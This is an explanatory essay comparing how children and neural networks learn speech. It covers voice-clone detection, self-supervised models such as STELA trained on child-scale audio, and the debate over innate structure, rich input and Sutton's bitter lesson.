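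AI voice clones convince most listeners. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports that the typical participant judged a real recording and a clone of the same person to be the same speaker 83 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for two real recordings of one person and 11 percent for two people with similar voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones sound realistic but not more human than real voices.

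Cloned speech can be easier to transcribe than real speech. In the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), a recogniser got 9.7 percent of the words wrong in cloned Greek speech and 16.7 percent wrong in real Greek recordings.

Like people, voice-cloning systems have been exposed to a great deal of speech before they get the short sample. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives the training data of Alibaba's voice-cloning model as more than five million hours, about as much as Whisper large-v3 was trained on. These systems learn only the voice from the sample and get the words from text that the user types, whereas the Americans who repeated Japanese words had to get them from the sound.

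## Neural networks trained on as much speech as a child hears

The adults who recognised a Japanese word from one recording had already learned a language by listening to people speak it. To see how much a machine can learn from the same preparation, researchers have trained neural networks on about as many hours of speech as a child hears, without transcripts or any other text. The networks learn to tell most speech sounds apart and start to recognise common words. So far they do well only with clean recordings, and usually after going through them dozens of times.

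### Dupoux's programme

Dupoux proposed experiments of this kind to study children, and called the approach reverse engineering. Researchers would build a system that learns from the kind and amount of speech an infant gets, then check whether it learns what infants learn. The system has to work at the full scale of real language, learn from input close to what reaches the child's ears and eyes, and be given the same tests as infants. If it passes, its inner workings don't have to match the grammar that linguists describe.

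Dupoux complained that existing theories were too vague to test. Psychologists explain infants' progress by "statistical learning" or "analogy", and many different programs would fit either term. Most of the programs that psychologists had written learned small invented languages, and nobody knew whether they would work on real speech. Mathematical studies of how a learner could work out a grammar usually assumed that the infant already hears an error-free string of phonemes, and didn't explain how the infant gets that far.

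If a network passes the tests, the speech it was trained on contains enough information to learn from, though children may learn from it differently. A failure is harder to interpret, because a better program might succeed with the same speech.

### STELA

Marvin Lavechin and others ran a test of this kind in *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* (2025). Their program, STELA, first learns to predict sound. One network turns the raw recording into a list of numbers every 10 milliseconds, and another summarises the lists so far and predicts the ones that come next. The training is contrastive, like that of wav2vec 2.0, so the network has to pick out the true continuation from pieces of sound taken from other moments. Unlike wav2vec 2.0, STELA predicts only from past sound, as a listener does.

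The network learns its own lists of numbers, so it can leave out details that don't help it predict, such as background hiss. It performs better if it keeps track of which speech sounds tend to follow which.

Next, the program groups similar lists and replaces each list with its group's number, so a stretch of speech becomes a string such as 14, 14, 203, 203, 8. Another network then learns to predict the next number, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The program receives no information about phonemes or words. According to *From Babble to Words* (2024), the units it finds last about a quarter as long as a phoneme.

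The researchers trained separate copies on English and French audiobooks. The smallest amount was 50 hours, which a child hears in one to seven weeks if overheard speech counts. The largest was 3,200 hours, their estimate of how much speech a child hears in the first three years.

### "Bat" or "bit"

The test for speech sounds is called ABX, and each trial uses three recordings. Suppose A is "bat", B is "bit", and X is another recording of "bat". The program measures how far the network's numbers for X are from its numbers for A and for B. If the distances are 0.30 to A and 0.45 to B, the network passes the trial because X is closer to A. It fails if X is closer to B. Random guessing would pass half the time. The test imitates laboratory studies in which researchers use infants' listening preferences to infer whether two syllables sound the same to the infants.

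Räsänen reports that STELA was right 75 percent of the time on the language it was trained on after 50 hours of speech, and just over 81 percent after 3,200 hours. In *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*, Räsänen and Kocharov (2025) found that a network of the same type was already right 63 percent of the time before any training. The two tests may not have used the same recordings, but the comparison suggests that the first 50 hours added roughly 12 points and the next 3,150 hours about six.

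At every stage, STELA did better on the language it had learned from than on the other one. Infants show the same bias. *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* notes that infants learning American English distinguish *r* from *l* more easily than infants learning Japanese do, before either group has said a word. The usual explanation is that infants have already formed the phoneme categories of their language and hear foreign sounds through them. STELA shows that a learner can have the bias without starting from such categories. Lavechin and others suggest that the categories may result from early language learning rather than be required for it.

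STELA also kept improving on the foreign language, while infants get worse at foreign contrasts during their first year. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Infant studies mostly use pairs of sounds that the infant's own language doesn't distinguish, whereas the STELA test used every pair in the foreign language, including many that both languages share.

### "Camp" or "pamp"

The test for words is called spot-the-word. In one trial, a speech synthesiser says "camp" and then "pamp", which could be a word but isn't. The network passes if it assigns "camp" the higher probability. The researchers used only real words that had come up in training, and paired each with an invented word of similar structure.

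After 3,200 hours, STELA chose the real word almost 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. One way to read that score is to imagine a network that knows some words for certain and guesses at the rest. If it knows a share *k* of them, then

k + (1 − k) × 0.5 = 0.63

k = 0.26

So STELA scored like a learner that recognised about a quarter of the words it had heard. It did best on the words it had heard most often, as children do.

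A three-year-old can do far more than STELA. Even a child who knew only a quarter of these words would know what they meant, whereas STELA can't learn meanings because its only input is sound. More hours of speech would probably not close the gap, since Räsänen notes that STELA's word score was rising only slowly by the end.

Networks can also pick up new words quickly once they have had some general training. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* repeats, with networks, Saffran, Aslin and Newport's experiment in which eight-month-olds found invented words in two minutes of continuous syllables. The researchers played networks a random stream of syllables, then a stream made of four three-syllable words, and measured how well the networks predicted each syllable without any training on the task. The networks' ability to detect the words developed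 over the course of their general training. This fits the idea that the infants' two minutes of learning depended on the months of listening before it.

### Recordings from children's homes

Audiobooks are clean recordings of one person reading clearly. In recordings from a microphone that a child wears at home, speech is on average only 0 to 10 decibels stronger than the noise, where 0 means they are equally strong. People also interrupt each other, walk out of the room and shout over the washing machine.

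In *Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data* (2024), Lavechin and others trained the same kind of network on English and French home recordings. The native-language advantage seen in the audiobook networks disappeared, and a network trained on English no longer handled English sounds better than one trained on French.

The researchers then trained the network only on the parts of the recording that contained speech, helped it tell speakers apart, and added altered copies of the sound so that it would learn to ignore differences in pitch and room echo. This restored part, but not all, of the native-language advantage.

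The original failure probably has to do with the prediction task. In a home recording, a network can often recognise the true continuation by the speaker's voice or the hum of the fridge, so it can do well without learning much about speech sounds. Each fix makes that shortcut less useful.

Lavechin and others call the fixes inductive biases, meaning anything that leads a learner to prefer some generalisations over others before it sees the data. They argue that infants plausibly have such biases, citing studies of infants and other animals. The experiment can't show whether infants are born able to separate voices from noise or learn to do it in their first weeks. Infants also have abilities that the network lacked, such as locating a voice with two ears and attending to one speaker, which may be why the fixes restored only part of the advantage.

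Lavechin and colleagues found in later work on transcribing toddlers' speech that home recordings are still better training material for some purposes. As of March 2026, they knew of only two self-supervised networks trained on day-long home recordings.

### Adding pictures

Infants also see what people are talking about. Researchers had already trained networks on photographs paired with spoken descriptions, and the networks learned which words go with which objects. But the training used hundreds of thousands of pairs, many more than the number of times an infant hears the name of something in view.

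Khorrami and Räsänen (2024), in *A model of early word acquisition based on realistic-scale audiovisual naming events*, cut the number to a realistic size. They started from recordings that other researchers had made with cameras on the heads of infants aged 7 to 11 months at mealtimes. Infants spent about 56 minutes a day at meals, and the object was there to see about half the time when somebody named it. For each word, the daily number of useful namings is therefore

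namings per hour × 0.935 hours × 0.5

If the adults say "spoon" three times an hour, the infant hears the word while seeing a spoon 1.4 times a day, or about 250 times in six months.

The network first learned from speech alone, to simulate the first six months of life. It was trained on 1,049 hours of audiobooks and of people reading out descriptions of photographs. This assumes that a child hears 5.8 hours of speech a day, the total for children on Rossel Island, which the researchers call a liberal estimate for North America. Next, the network was given photographs of everyday scenes, each with a spoken sentence such as "A kitchen, with oven, refrigerator, dishwasher, and bar with stools." It learned to produce similar numbers for a photograph and a sentence that belonged together, and different numbers for ones that did not. The data had no labels for the words in the sentences or the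 objects in the photographs.

To test what the network had learned, the researchers played it a single word and showed it two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Simulated age | Namings so far, all words | Right picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 50.0 |
| 8 months | 1,450 | 57.8 |
| 10 months | 2,901 | 67.8 |
| 12 months | 4,351 | 72.8 |

By a simulated age of one year, the network did better than chance on 75 of the 80 kinds of object. Some words had come up only six times in the pictures, and the most common had come up 267 times.

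Pictures also helped the network recognise words by sound. In another test, the researchers played it 20 recordings of each of 89 words that infants often know, and checked whether recordings of the same word produced similar numbers. The score rose from 60.1 percent after listening alone to 80.7 percent after six months of pictures, although the pictures came with very little extra speech. When the researchers left out the initial thousand hours of listening, the network learned nothing from the same few thousand examples with pictures.

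After the listening phase, the network was wrong in 7.1 percent of ABX trials, while STELA was wrong in about 19 percent after training on three times as many hours of speech. The comparison is rough because this network uses sound from after a gap as well as before it, and the researchers tested it on audiobooks from the collection that supplied over half of its training speech. Still, at this scale, the design of the network and its training seem to matter more than a few thousand extra hours.

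Khorrami and Räsänen also compared the network's vocabulary with parents' reports of which words their infants understand, and found the sizes similar. The result depends on what counts as knowing a word. They drew three curves for the network, counting a word as known if the network chose the right picture more often than chance, two thirds of the time, or four fifths. The parents chose from a list of hundreds of words, while the network had only 80 to learn.

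The network also had some advantages over an infant. It went through its 1,049 hours 100 times, and the part that processes images had already learned from a large standard collection of photographs. In the photographs, giraffes and ovens appear in different places, which makes it easier to match words to objects than it would be at a single kitchen table. Unlike an infant, though, the network had nobody to look at it, point to things, or answer it.

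Related experiments address whether infants need to learn sounds before words or words before sounds. Räsänen describes a 2023 study with Khorrami and others that varied how much a network learned from listening and how much from pictures. Whatever the balance, the network first learned to tell phonemes apart, then words, and then learned what the words referred to. Other networks trained on pictures and speech learned to mark word boundaries, although this was not part of their task. A learner may therefore not have to finish one level before starting the next, even if its skills appear in order.

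### Synthetic speech to children

It is hard to tell why home recordings are so difficult to learn from, because they differ from audiobooks in noise, vocabulary, speaking style and number of speakers all at once. They are also private, which makes them hard to share.

Räsänen and Kocharov generated the speech artificially. They trained a language model on transcripts of parents talking to children so that it could write new sentences suited to a child of a given age, and a speech synthesiser read the sentences aloud. Both programs learned from transcripts, which an infant doesn't have, but this doesn't matter because the programs stand in for the parent, not the child.

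The researchers made six sets of about 100 hours of speech each, all in one voice. The words came from audiobooks, real transcripts of parents' speech, or the language model, and the synthesiser read each version in a neutral and a more expressive style. A network like STELA's then learned from each set separately, going through it 50 times.

The network learned faster from speech written for children than from books, and faster from expressive speech than from neutral reading. With either, it came close to its best scores by the second pass through the data. But the final scores were slightly higher for books and neutral reading. Räsänen and Kocharov think the network began to fit the details of the small child-directed sets too closely. The invented sentences worked as well as the real transcripts.

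This is weak evidence that the way people talk to children makes learning easier. The synthesiser was not trained on speech to infants, and its "expressive" style came from recordings of adults speaking to adults. An earlier word-finding program described by Dupoux did no better on real speech to infants than on speech to adults. The method is mainly useful because it lets researchers change one thing at a time.

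Räsänen also describes an experiment in which Cruz Blandón and others trained networks first on speech filtered to sound as it does in the womb, then on ordinary speech. The early exposure changed the course of later learning but didn't make the networks resemble infants more closely overall.

### Studies that start from transcripts

Some of the best-known work on child-sized data leaves out speech recognition. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and others trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with a written transcript of what people said. The network learned to connect some words with the things they named. Khorrami and Räsänen object that a transcript separates the words and always spells them the same way, which removes a major part of the infant's problem. Vong acknowledged the limitation in PsyPost's *AI autonomously learns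 language through the experience of a single child*, noting that children learning from raw speech must also learn to divide it up.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on the transcripts of recordings from 20 families. A version of GPT-2 trained on one family's transcripts, about 142,000 words or pieces of words on average, preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair 55 percent of the time. When trained on all 20 families' transcripts, or 2.8 million words or pieces of words, it did so 67 percent of the time. On questions about everyday knowledge, none of the models did better than guessing.

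The child-sized model learned from transcripts produced by Whisper large-v3, a recogniser trained on about five million hours of speech. The result is therefore evidence about learning grammar from few words, but not about learning to recognise words in speech.

Learning from text is much easier than learning from speech. According to Räsänen and Kocharov, the best text models come close to human performance on grammar tests after training on about as many words as a 12- to 14-year-old has heard. *From Babble to Words* describes the gap between text and audio models as still substantial.

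### One network for each child

In the most ambitious experiment so far, *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 American families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day during each child's first thousand days. They have finished analyzing the recordings of eight children, each of whom had 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech nearby, or 6 to 27 million words.

The researchers trained a separate network for each child on the speech that child had heard, in the original order. One part of the network sorts the sound into 512 kinds of unit, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and another learns to predict the next unit. After each simulated day, the researchers trained the network again on speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones. They compare this to how the brain seems to replay experiences during sleep.

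The home recordings contained too much noise and echo to train on, so software transcribed the speech and a synthesiser read the transcripts out in eight clear female voices, one modelled on the mother's. The networks trained on this synthetic speech, so they got the words each child heard, in the right order, without the conditions in which STELA had failed.

On average, the networks learned 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes, most of them within 12 to 15 simulated months. The network for a child the researchers call Coral missed only the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. However, the standard was lenient. A phoneme counted as learned if at least 30 percent of its occurrences fell into units that mostly stood for it.

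The networks also learned the forms of thousands of words. The researchers counted a word as learned once a network had confidently predicted nearly all of it, as it was being said, at least 15 times. They compared these counts with monthly checklists on which parents marked the words their child understood. Coral understood 97 words at 12 months, and Coral's network had learned 91 at about the same age. Across the eight children, the vocabulary growth curves of child and network differed by an average of 22 days.

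That close match is partly a result of the method. The researchers adjusted three settings to fit each child's own progress. They set word learning to speed up at the age when the child knew about half the words on the list, and then found that the network learned half the words at about the same age. They did not fit the steepness of the curve this way, and the networks only partly captured how it differed between children. Predicting the sound of a word is also different from understanding it. The stronger result is that the words one child hears are enough for a network to learn thousands of word forms, if the words are clear and repeated often enough.

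Coral's network learned few words with one to five passes through each day's amount of speech, and needed 25 to 30 passes to keep up with Coral. At eight hours of speech a day, 25 passes amount to 200 hours of listening for each day of life. By that count, the network for the child with 6,600 hours of recordings processed about 165,000 hours, more than Moore's estimate for a human lifetime.

The number of words the network learned also depended heavily on the amount of speech it was given. Coral heard roughly ten million words a year. When the researchers gave the network 70 percent of each day's speech, it learned about 90 percent as many of the checklist words as it did with all of the speech. With 30 percent it learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10 percent it learned none.

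Children are much less sensitive than the network to how much speech they hear. In the poorest families Hart and Risley studied, a child heard about 1,100 hours of speech by age three, including overheard speech. At Dupoux's 0.4 seconds a word, that is 3.3 million words a year, or a third of Coral's total. Children who hear that little build vocabularies more slowly, but Dupoux points out that they start to talk at nearly the same age as others. A network that knows an eighth of the common words at the equivalent of age two is much further behind. Raviv and colleagues fitted the network's settings to Coral's full days of speech, so a network tuned for a smaller amount might do better.

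## Why people need less speech: the competing explanations

Children start to talk at nearly the same age whether they hear much speech or little, so something besides hours of speech must be helping them. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that, in general, a learner whose conclusions go far beyond its data must make up the difference with strong prior knowledge.

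Researchers disagree about what children start with and where it comes from. Some credit the way people represent words. Others credit evolution, or the sights and conversations that accompany speech. These explanations can all be partly right. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues, by contrast, that engineers do better when they stop trying to copy people. Much of the dispute took place in the 2017 article by Lake and colleagues and the 27 short replies that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with it.

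### Words made of familiar parts

Lake and colleagues distinguish learning by finding patterns from learning by building models. Finding patterns lets a learner attach the right label to an input, and Lake and colleagues put most of deep learning's successes, including speech recognition, in this category. A learner can also build a model of how the input came about and use it to explain things, imagine new cases and plan. They think people learn mostly by building models, and that compositionality, causal knowledge and learning to learn make this learning fast.

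Compositionality means making new things out of familiar parts. Spoken words are one of their examples, since a new word is usually a new sequence of old phonemes. The saving is large. Take a name of five phonemes that lasts 400 milliseconds. A recogniser receives it as 40 frames of 80 numbers, or 3,200 numbers. A listener who already knows the 39 phonemes of English only has to work out which five came, and in what order:

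5 × log₂(39) = 5 × 5.3 = about 26 yes-or-no choices

A listener who hears the name clearly once can settle 26 choices, but can't predict the 3,200 numbers the next time the name is spoken, because most of them change when the speaker changes.

Causal knowledge of speech is knowledge of what produces the sound. In 1967 the psychologist Alvin Liberman and others argued that listeners recognise speech by working out the vocal tract movements that produced it. Neighbouring phonemes blend, so the *d* in "deep" differs in sound from the *d* in "doom", although the tongue starts from nearly the same place. Lake and colleagues make the weaker claim that a learner needs some idea of how examples are produced, as their handwriting program had with pen strokes, but doesn't need a model of actual muscles.

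Learning to learn gives a listener knowledge of how much examples vary, which a single example can't provide. Someone who hears the name "Kofi Annan" once can't tell from that hearing how it will sound in a child's voice or over a bad telephone line. But the listener has heard thousands of other words in many voices, and knows that a change of pitch usually leaves a word the same while a change of vowel often makes a different one.

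Lake and colleagues doubt that ordinary networks would gain all this just from practice on many related tasks. They cite a network that learned 13 Atari video games by imitating expert networks and then learned new games faster than an untrained network would. It still needed one or two million frames, or roughly five to nine hours of play, to reach scores that people seem to reach in a few minutes. They acknowledge that the figure for people is an informal observation.

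Some linguists go further and argue that part of the structure is specific to language and present at birth. They start from a problem described by Dupoux, which is that a child hears a finite number of sentences but learns to understand an unlimited number. Many different grammars would fit the sentences the child has heard, so the child can't identify the right one from those sentences alone. Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that infants have an innate "language acquisition device", which rules out most of the possible grammars before the child hears anything. A small amount of speech would then be enough to set off an innate process, which would explain why children who hear very different amounts of speech reach the early milestones at similar ages.

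The proposal that people are born with knowledge of language is strongest for grammar and weaker for the sounds and words that a recogniser needs. Some languages have three vowels and others more than twenty, and the number of consonants ranges from six to more than a hundred. An infant therefore has to learn its language's sounds, as well as all of its words. At most, it could be born expecting speech to consist of a limited set of recurring sounds.

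### Who puts the structure there?

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at Google's DeepMind wrote the most direct reply, *Building machines that learn and think for themselves*. They accept the list of ingredients but object to engineers supplying them by hand. Programmers can borrow models from physics and psychology, but nobody has a comparable theory of human dialogue or Japanese cooking.

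They also question whether the handwriting program really used so little data. Lake and his co-workers knew from a lifetime of writing that characters consist of pen strokes, and they built this knowledge into the program. The same objection applies to the 2014 program that learned Japanese words from ten hours of speech. Its designers already knew that words consist of short units with a beginning, a middle and an end, and they gave the program a model of that form.

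Botvinick and colleagues prefer to let a network acquire such biases through training. Training on thousands of small problems, each with a few examples, is slow but produces a network that learns quickly from a few examples. Meta later used this idea in Omnilingual ASR, where ten transcribed recordings of an unfamiliar language removed almost half the errors.

Lake and colleagues say they are less committed to any particular account of where the ingredients come from. They want machines to have them, whether from a programmer, evolution or experience. They also concede that they built into the handwriting program some important structure that people might learn, and that a human-like machine should learn it too.

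The evidence suggests that a learner doesn't need to start with phoneme-like parts to learn speech, since wav2vec 2.0 and STELA both learned about a language's sounds without starting from phoneme categories. Both networks formed small units of their own, though, so neither result shows that a learner can do without parts altogether.

In another reply, psychologists at Stanford and San Francisco State University argued that fixed, explicit parts leave out the many ways context changes how each part behaves. In speech, for example, the sound of a phoneme depends on its neighbours, the speaker and the speaking rate. A network trained on continuous speech can learn these effects without anyone listing them.

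Models built from parts also need more computing. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the best structured model is often impractical because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. The 2014 program revised its units thousands of times over the same ten hours of speech, so it saved data by doing far more computation on each recording.

If adults can learn a word from one hearing because its parts are familiar, they should do much worse with words made of unfamiliar sounds. If they did equally well with both, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. The Japanese experiment couldn't test this, because its sounds were mostly familiar to English speakers and its scrambled-unit versions tested a program rather than people.

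To make the case against innate structure for language, researchers would need a general-purpose learner that learns as much as a child does from the speech a child hears. The networks that Raviv and colleagues trained for individual children came closest, but only with clean synthetic voices and many repetitions. This doesn't establish that infants need a language device. Researchers have tried only a few designs, and the fixes that helped with home recordings, such as ignoring differences in pitch and echo, had nothing to do with grammar.

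### Learning before the count begins

Colleagues of Lake and his collaborators often objected that comparing people and networks on a single task means little, because people bring so much experience to it. This objection is plainly right for adults, such as the Americans who matched Japanese words.

A newborn has heard only some muffled speech in the womb, so here the objection rests on evolution. On this view, natural selection was a long round of training, and a child's first years are only the fine-tuning.

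Zador (2019), a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives the fullest version in *A critique of pure learning*. He starts with supervised learning. One network that answers questions about images learned from more than ten million labelled examples. To get as many in a year, a child would have to ask a question every second or two while awake. The deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton conclude that children must learn mainly from unlabelled experience.

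Zador doubts that this is enough, because many animals are competent when they are too young to have learned much. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches. Different species of deer mouse dig burrows of different shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows in the shape typical of their own. Zador concludes that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes, which also prepare them to learn particular things quickly.

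On this view, evolution adjusts the brain's wiring over many generations, and within that process each animal learns during its own lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do both jobs at once. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

The genome limits how much evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can hold two bits. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits:

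genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

brain wiring: 10¹¹ cells × 10³ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold a list of the brain's connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore carry general rules for wiring the brain.

Whisper's large model has 1,550 million adjustable numbers, which take up about 3.1 gigabytes at two bytes each, four times what the whole genome can hold. Engineers who fine-tune the model start with all of those numbers, but because of the bottleneck, a baby can't inherit anything like that much information.

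Genes could provide a brain that readily learns one kind of thing. Zador's example is the map of space in a rat's brain. Young rats form one the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each rat has to learn the map of its own surroundings. Language may work the same way, with inherited circuits in the brain's language areas that let a child quickly learn the words and grammar of any language. Zador doesn't say what these circuits contain, which people building speech recognisers would want to know.

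Calling evolution pretraining also doesn't make our ancestors' total hours of listening comparable to Whisper's 680,000. Training adjusted wav2vec 2.0's parameters according to how well the model predicted thousands of hidden pieces of sound. Natural selection responds only to how many offspring an individual leaves, so a lifetime of listening has very little effect on the next generation's genes.

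Most of those ancestors also heard no speech. According to Zador, the basic plan of the neocortex, the part of the brain that much of human intelligence depends on, was in place about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Most of the evolutionary training was therefore in hearing, seeing and moving, so people more likely inherited general skills, such as following one sound in a noisy place, than anything specific to words.

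Lake and colleagues accept that evolution could have produced the ingredients they propose, but they doubt that more training would do the same for a network whose design stays fixed. Evolution varies the design of the brain, while ordinary training only adjusts the strength of the connections in one network. Changes to a network's design come from researchers. The deep networks of 2012, for example, needed far less speech than the older models, and engineers had found their design by trying many others.

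A network's design can help it before it learns anything. Räsänen and Kocharov's untrained network told speech sounds apart better than chance. Its designers had given it a small built-in advantage, like the larger one Zador thinks evolution gave infants.

If earlier learning within a lifetime explains why people need less speech, people who know less should need more examples. Much of the evidence fits this, including the children who took so long to learn their first colour word and the network that learned nothing from pictures without earlier listening. In Carey and Bartlett's study, however, children who knew many colour words learned "chromium" no better than those who knew a few, though the study was small enough to miss a moderate difference.

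The evolutionary version is harder to test because it can explain almost any human advantage after the fact. It would count against this version if a network with a simple, general design learned as fast as a child from one pass through the child's recordings. No network trained on child-sized amounts of speech has done this. Even if one did, that would show only that evolution wasn't necessary, and infants might still depend on it.

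### More than sound

The third explanation is that counting only the speech leaves out most of what a child learns from. A recogniser gets only the sound, but a child who hears the same hour of speech also sees who is talking and what they are holding, can reach for it, and can get an answer by making a noise.

Zador allows that a powerful enough method could learn without labels from the large amount of sensation a child receives. Few of the things a child sees in its first ten million seconds, or about 2,800 hours, come with a label. LeCun, whose work on networks for images helped to start deep learning, has compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing, and learning from rewards is the cherry.

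Children may also need less speech because they can influence what they hear. In another reply to Lake and colleagues, Oudeyer, of the French research institute Inria, says that curiosity, learning from other people and having a body guide a child's exploration. Engineers choose the recordings a network is trained on, whereas a toddler who doesn't know what something is can point at it and is likely to hear its name.

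People can learn a lot from others in a few seconds. Three Stanford psychologists tested this with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. They had 20 people play for five minutes. The ten who first read a short description of how the game works averaged 2,440 points, while the ten who knew only which keys to press averaged 1,333. A well-known network from 2015 was trained for about 924 hours on each Atari game.

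Written instructions help only people who can already read, but infants can use simpler cues. Lake and colleagues review evidence that infants expect other people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. A child who assumes this can guess that a new word refers to whatever the speaker is looking at or reaching for, which rules out most things in the room.

Babbling may also provide an infant with data. Each time a baby says "ba", it feels its lips close and hears the result, so it gets a movement paired with a sound. No recogniser described in the earlier sections gets anything similar. These pairs could teach the baby how mouth movements produce speech, the causal knowledge that Lake and colleagues think matters.

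Babbling comes too late to explain the earliest steps, however. Many infants recognise a few words before they can say any syllable clearly.

Pictures have the best experimental support. Khorrami and Räsänen found that photographs helped their network recognise spoken words with very little extra speech. But they tried only a thousand hours of prior listening or none, so the experiment doesn't show how many hours of speech the pictures replaced.

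People who have been blind from birth understand speech, so sight can't be necessary, though it may still help. Touch and conversation could make up for its absence. A fair test would compare how much speech blind and sighted children need to hear to reach the same vocabulary, but none of the studies of children's recordings compared the two groups.

The children in the Tseltal village pose a stronger challenge to the role of conversation. Adults there seldom talk to small children. If children needed few hours of speech mainly because adults reply to them, these children should have lagged far behind in babbling and first words, but Casillas and colleagues found no sign that they did. The village infants do spend most of the day on their mothers' backs, where they can see and feel a great deal, so the result counts against conversation with adults more than against the explanation as a whole.

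Machines also have richer input than speech alone, because their language models are trained on text. A comparison that includes the sights and conversations a child learns from should include that text too.

Rich input also doesn't explain why the adults made few mistakes when matching Japanese words. They heard the words through a computer, with no scene, no speaker to watch and no meaning to attach. They must have relied on abilities they had already learned or inherited.

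### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) uses speech recognition as evidence in a different argument. He concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that can use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

The reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount of it, which would leave adding knowledge as the only way to improve a program. This helps for a few years, and the researchers find it satisfying. Later it stops helping or gets in the way, and a simpler program that uses far more computing overtakes it. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people play. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later.

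Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded in the 1970s. Some entrants used what experts knew about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which relied on statistics and did much more calculation, and these won. Deep networks continued the trend, with more computing, larger training sets and even less human knowledge. Sutton calls it "a colossal waste" of time that researchers tried to build systems that worked the way they believed their own minds did.

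The later history of recognisers mostly supports this. They kept using expert knowledge of phonemes, in the form of pronunciation dictionaries, until networks such as Deep Speech 2 did without them. Engineers succeeded with less structure and far more data, the opposite of what Moore had hoped for.

Sutton's argument is about computing, though people often read it as an argument about data. The difference matters in speech recognition, where more hours of audio brought Whisper smaller and smaller gains in English. Self-supervised learning greatly reduced the need for transcripts, and it fits Sutton's description well. It is a general method that requires no knowledge of phonemes and uses extra computing to go through the same recordings hundreds of times.

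Some built-in knowledge always remains in a network's design. Connectionist temporal classification assumes that letters come in the same order as their sounds. The first layers of Deep Speech 2 detect the same patterns throughout a recording, because a sound can come at any moment. Sutton accepts similar assumptions in image recognition, where modern networks still treat an object as the same wherever it appears. The dispute with Lake and colleagues is therefore partly about how much structure is too much, and neither side gives a rule for deciding.

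Lake and colleagues say their article has little bearing on research that doesn't try to copy people, and they quote a textbook's remark that inventors succeeded at flight once they stopped imitating birds. Zador answers that an aeroplane can't dive into the water and catch a fish, and thinks machines meant to do what people do will have to work on principles similar to those of people.

Speech recognisers are hard for both sides to explain. A recogniser's transcript counts as correct if it matches what a careful listener would write down. Yet Whisper large-v3 outperformed human listeners in most noisy conditions, after a kind of training that no person goes through. It also makes mistakes that no careful listener would make.

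The gap matters most where there is little speech to collect. Computing gets cheaper every year, but recordings of a language with a few thousand speakers don't become more plentiful at the same rate. A recogniser that learned as a child does would be useful for such languages immediately, whether it relied on built-in knowledge or a better general method. Sutton would not object to the general method, since his essay ends by asking for machines that can make discoveries as people do, without having people's discoveries built in.

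Sutton's lesson would be in doubt if recognisers with hand-built knowledge of speech kept outperforming those without it as both computing and data grew. Google's 2017 experiment came closest to showing this, but its hand-written dictionary helped only with proper names and rare words, and the newest systems don't use one.
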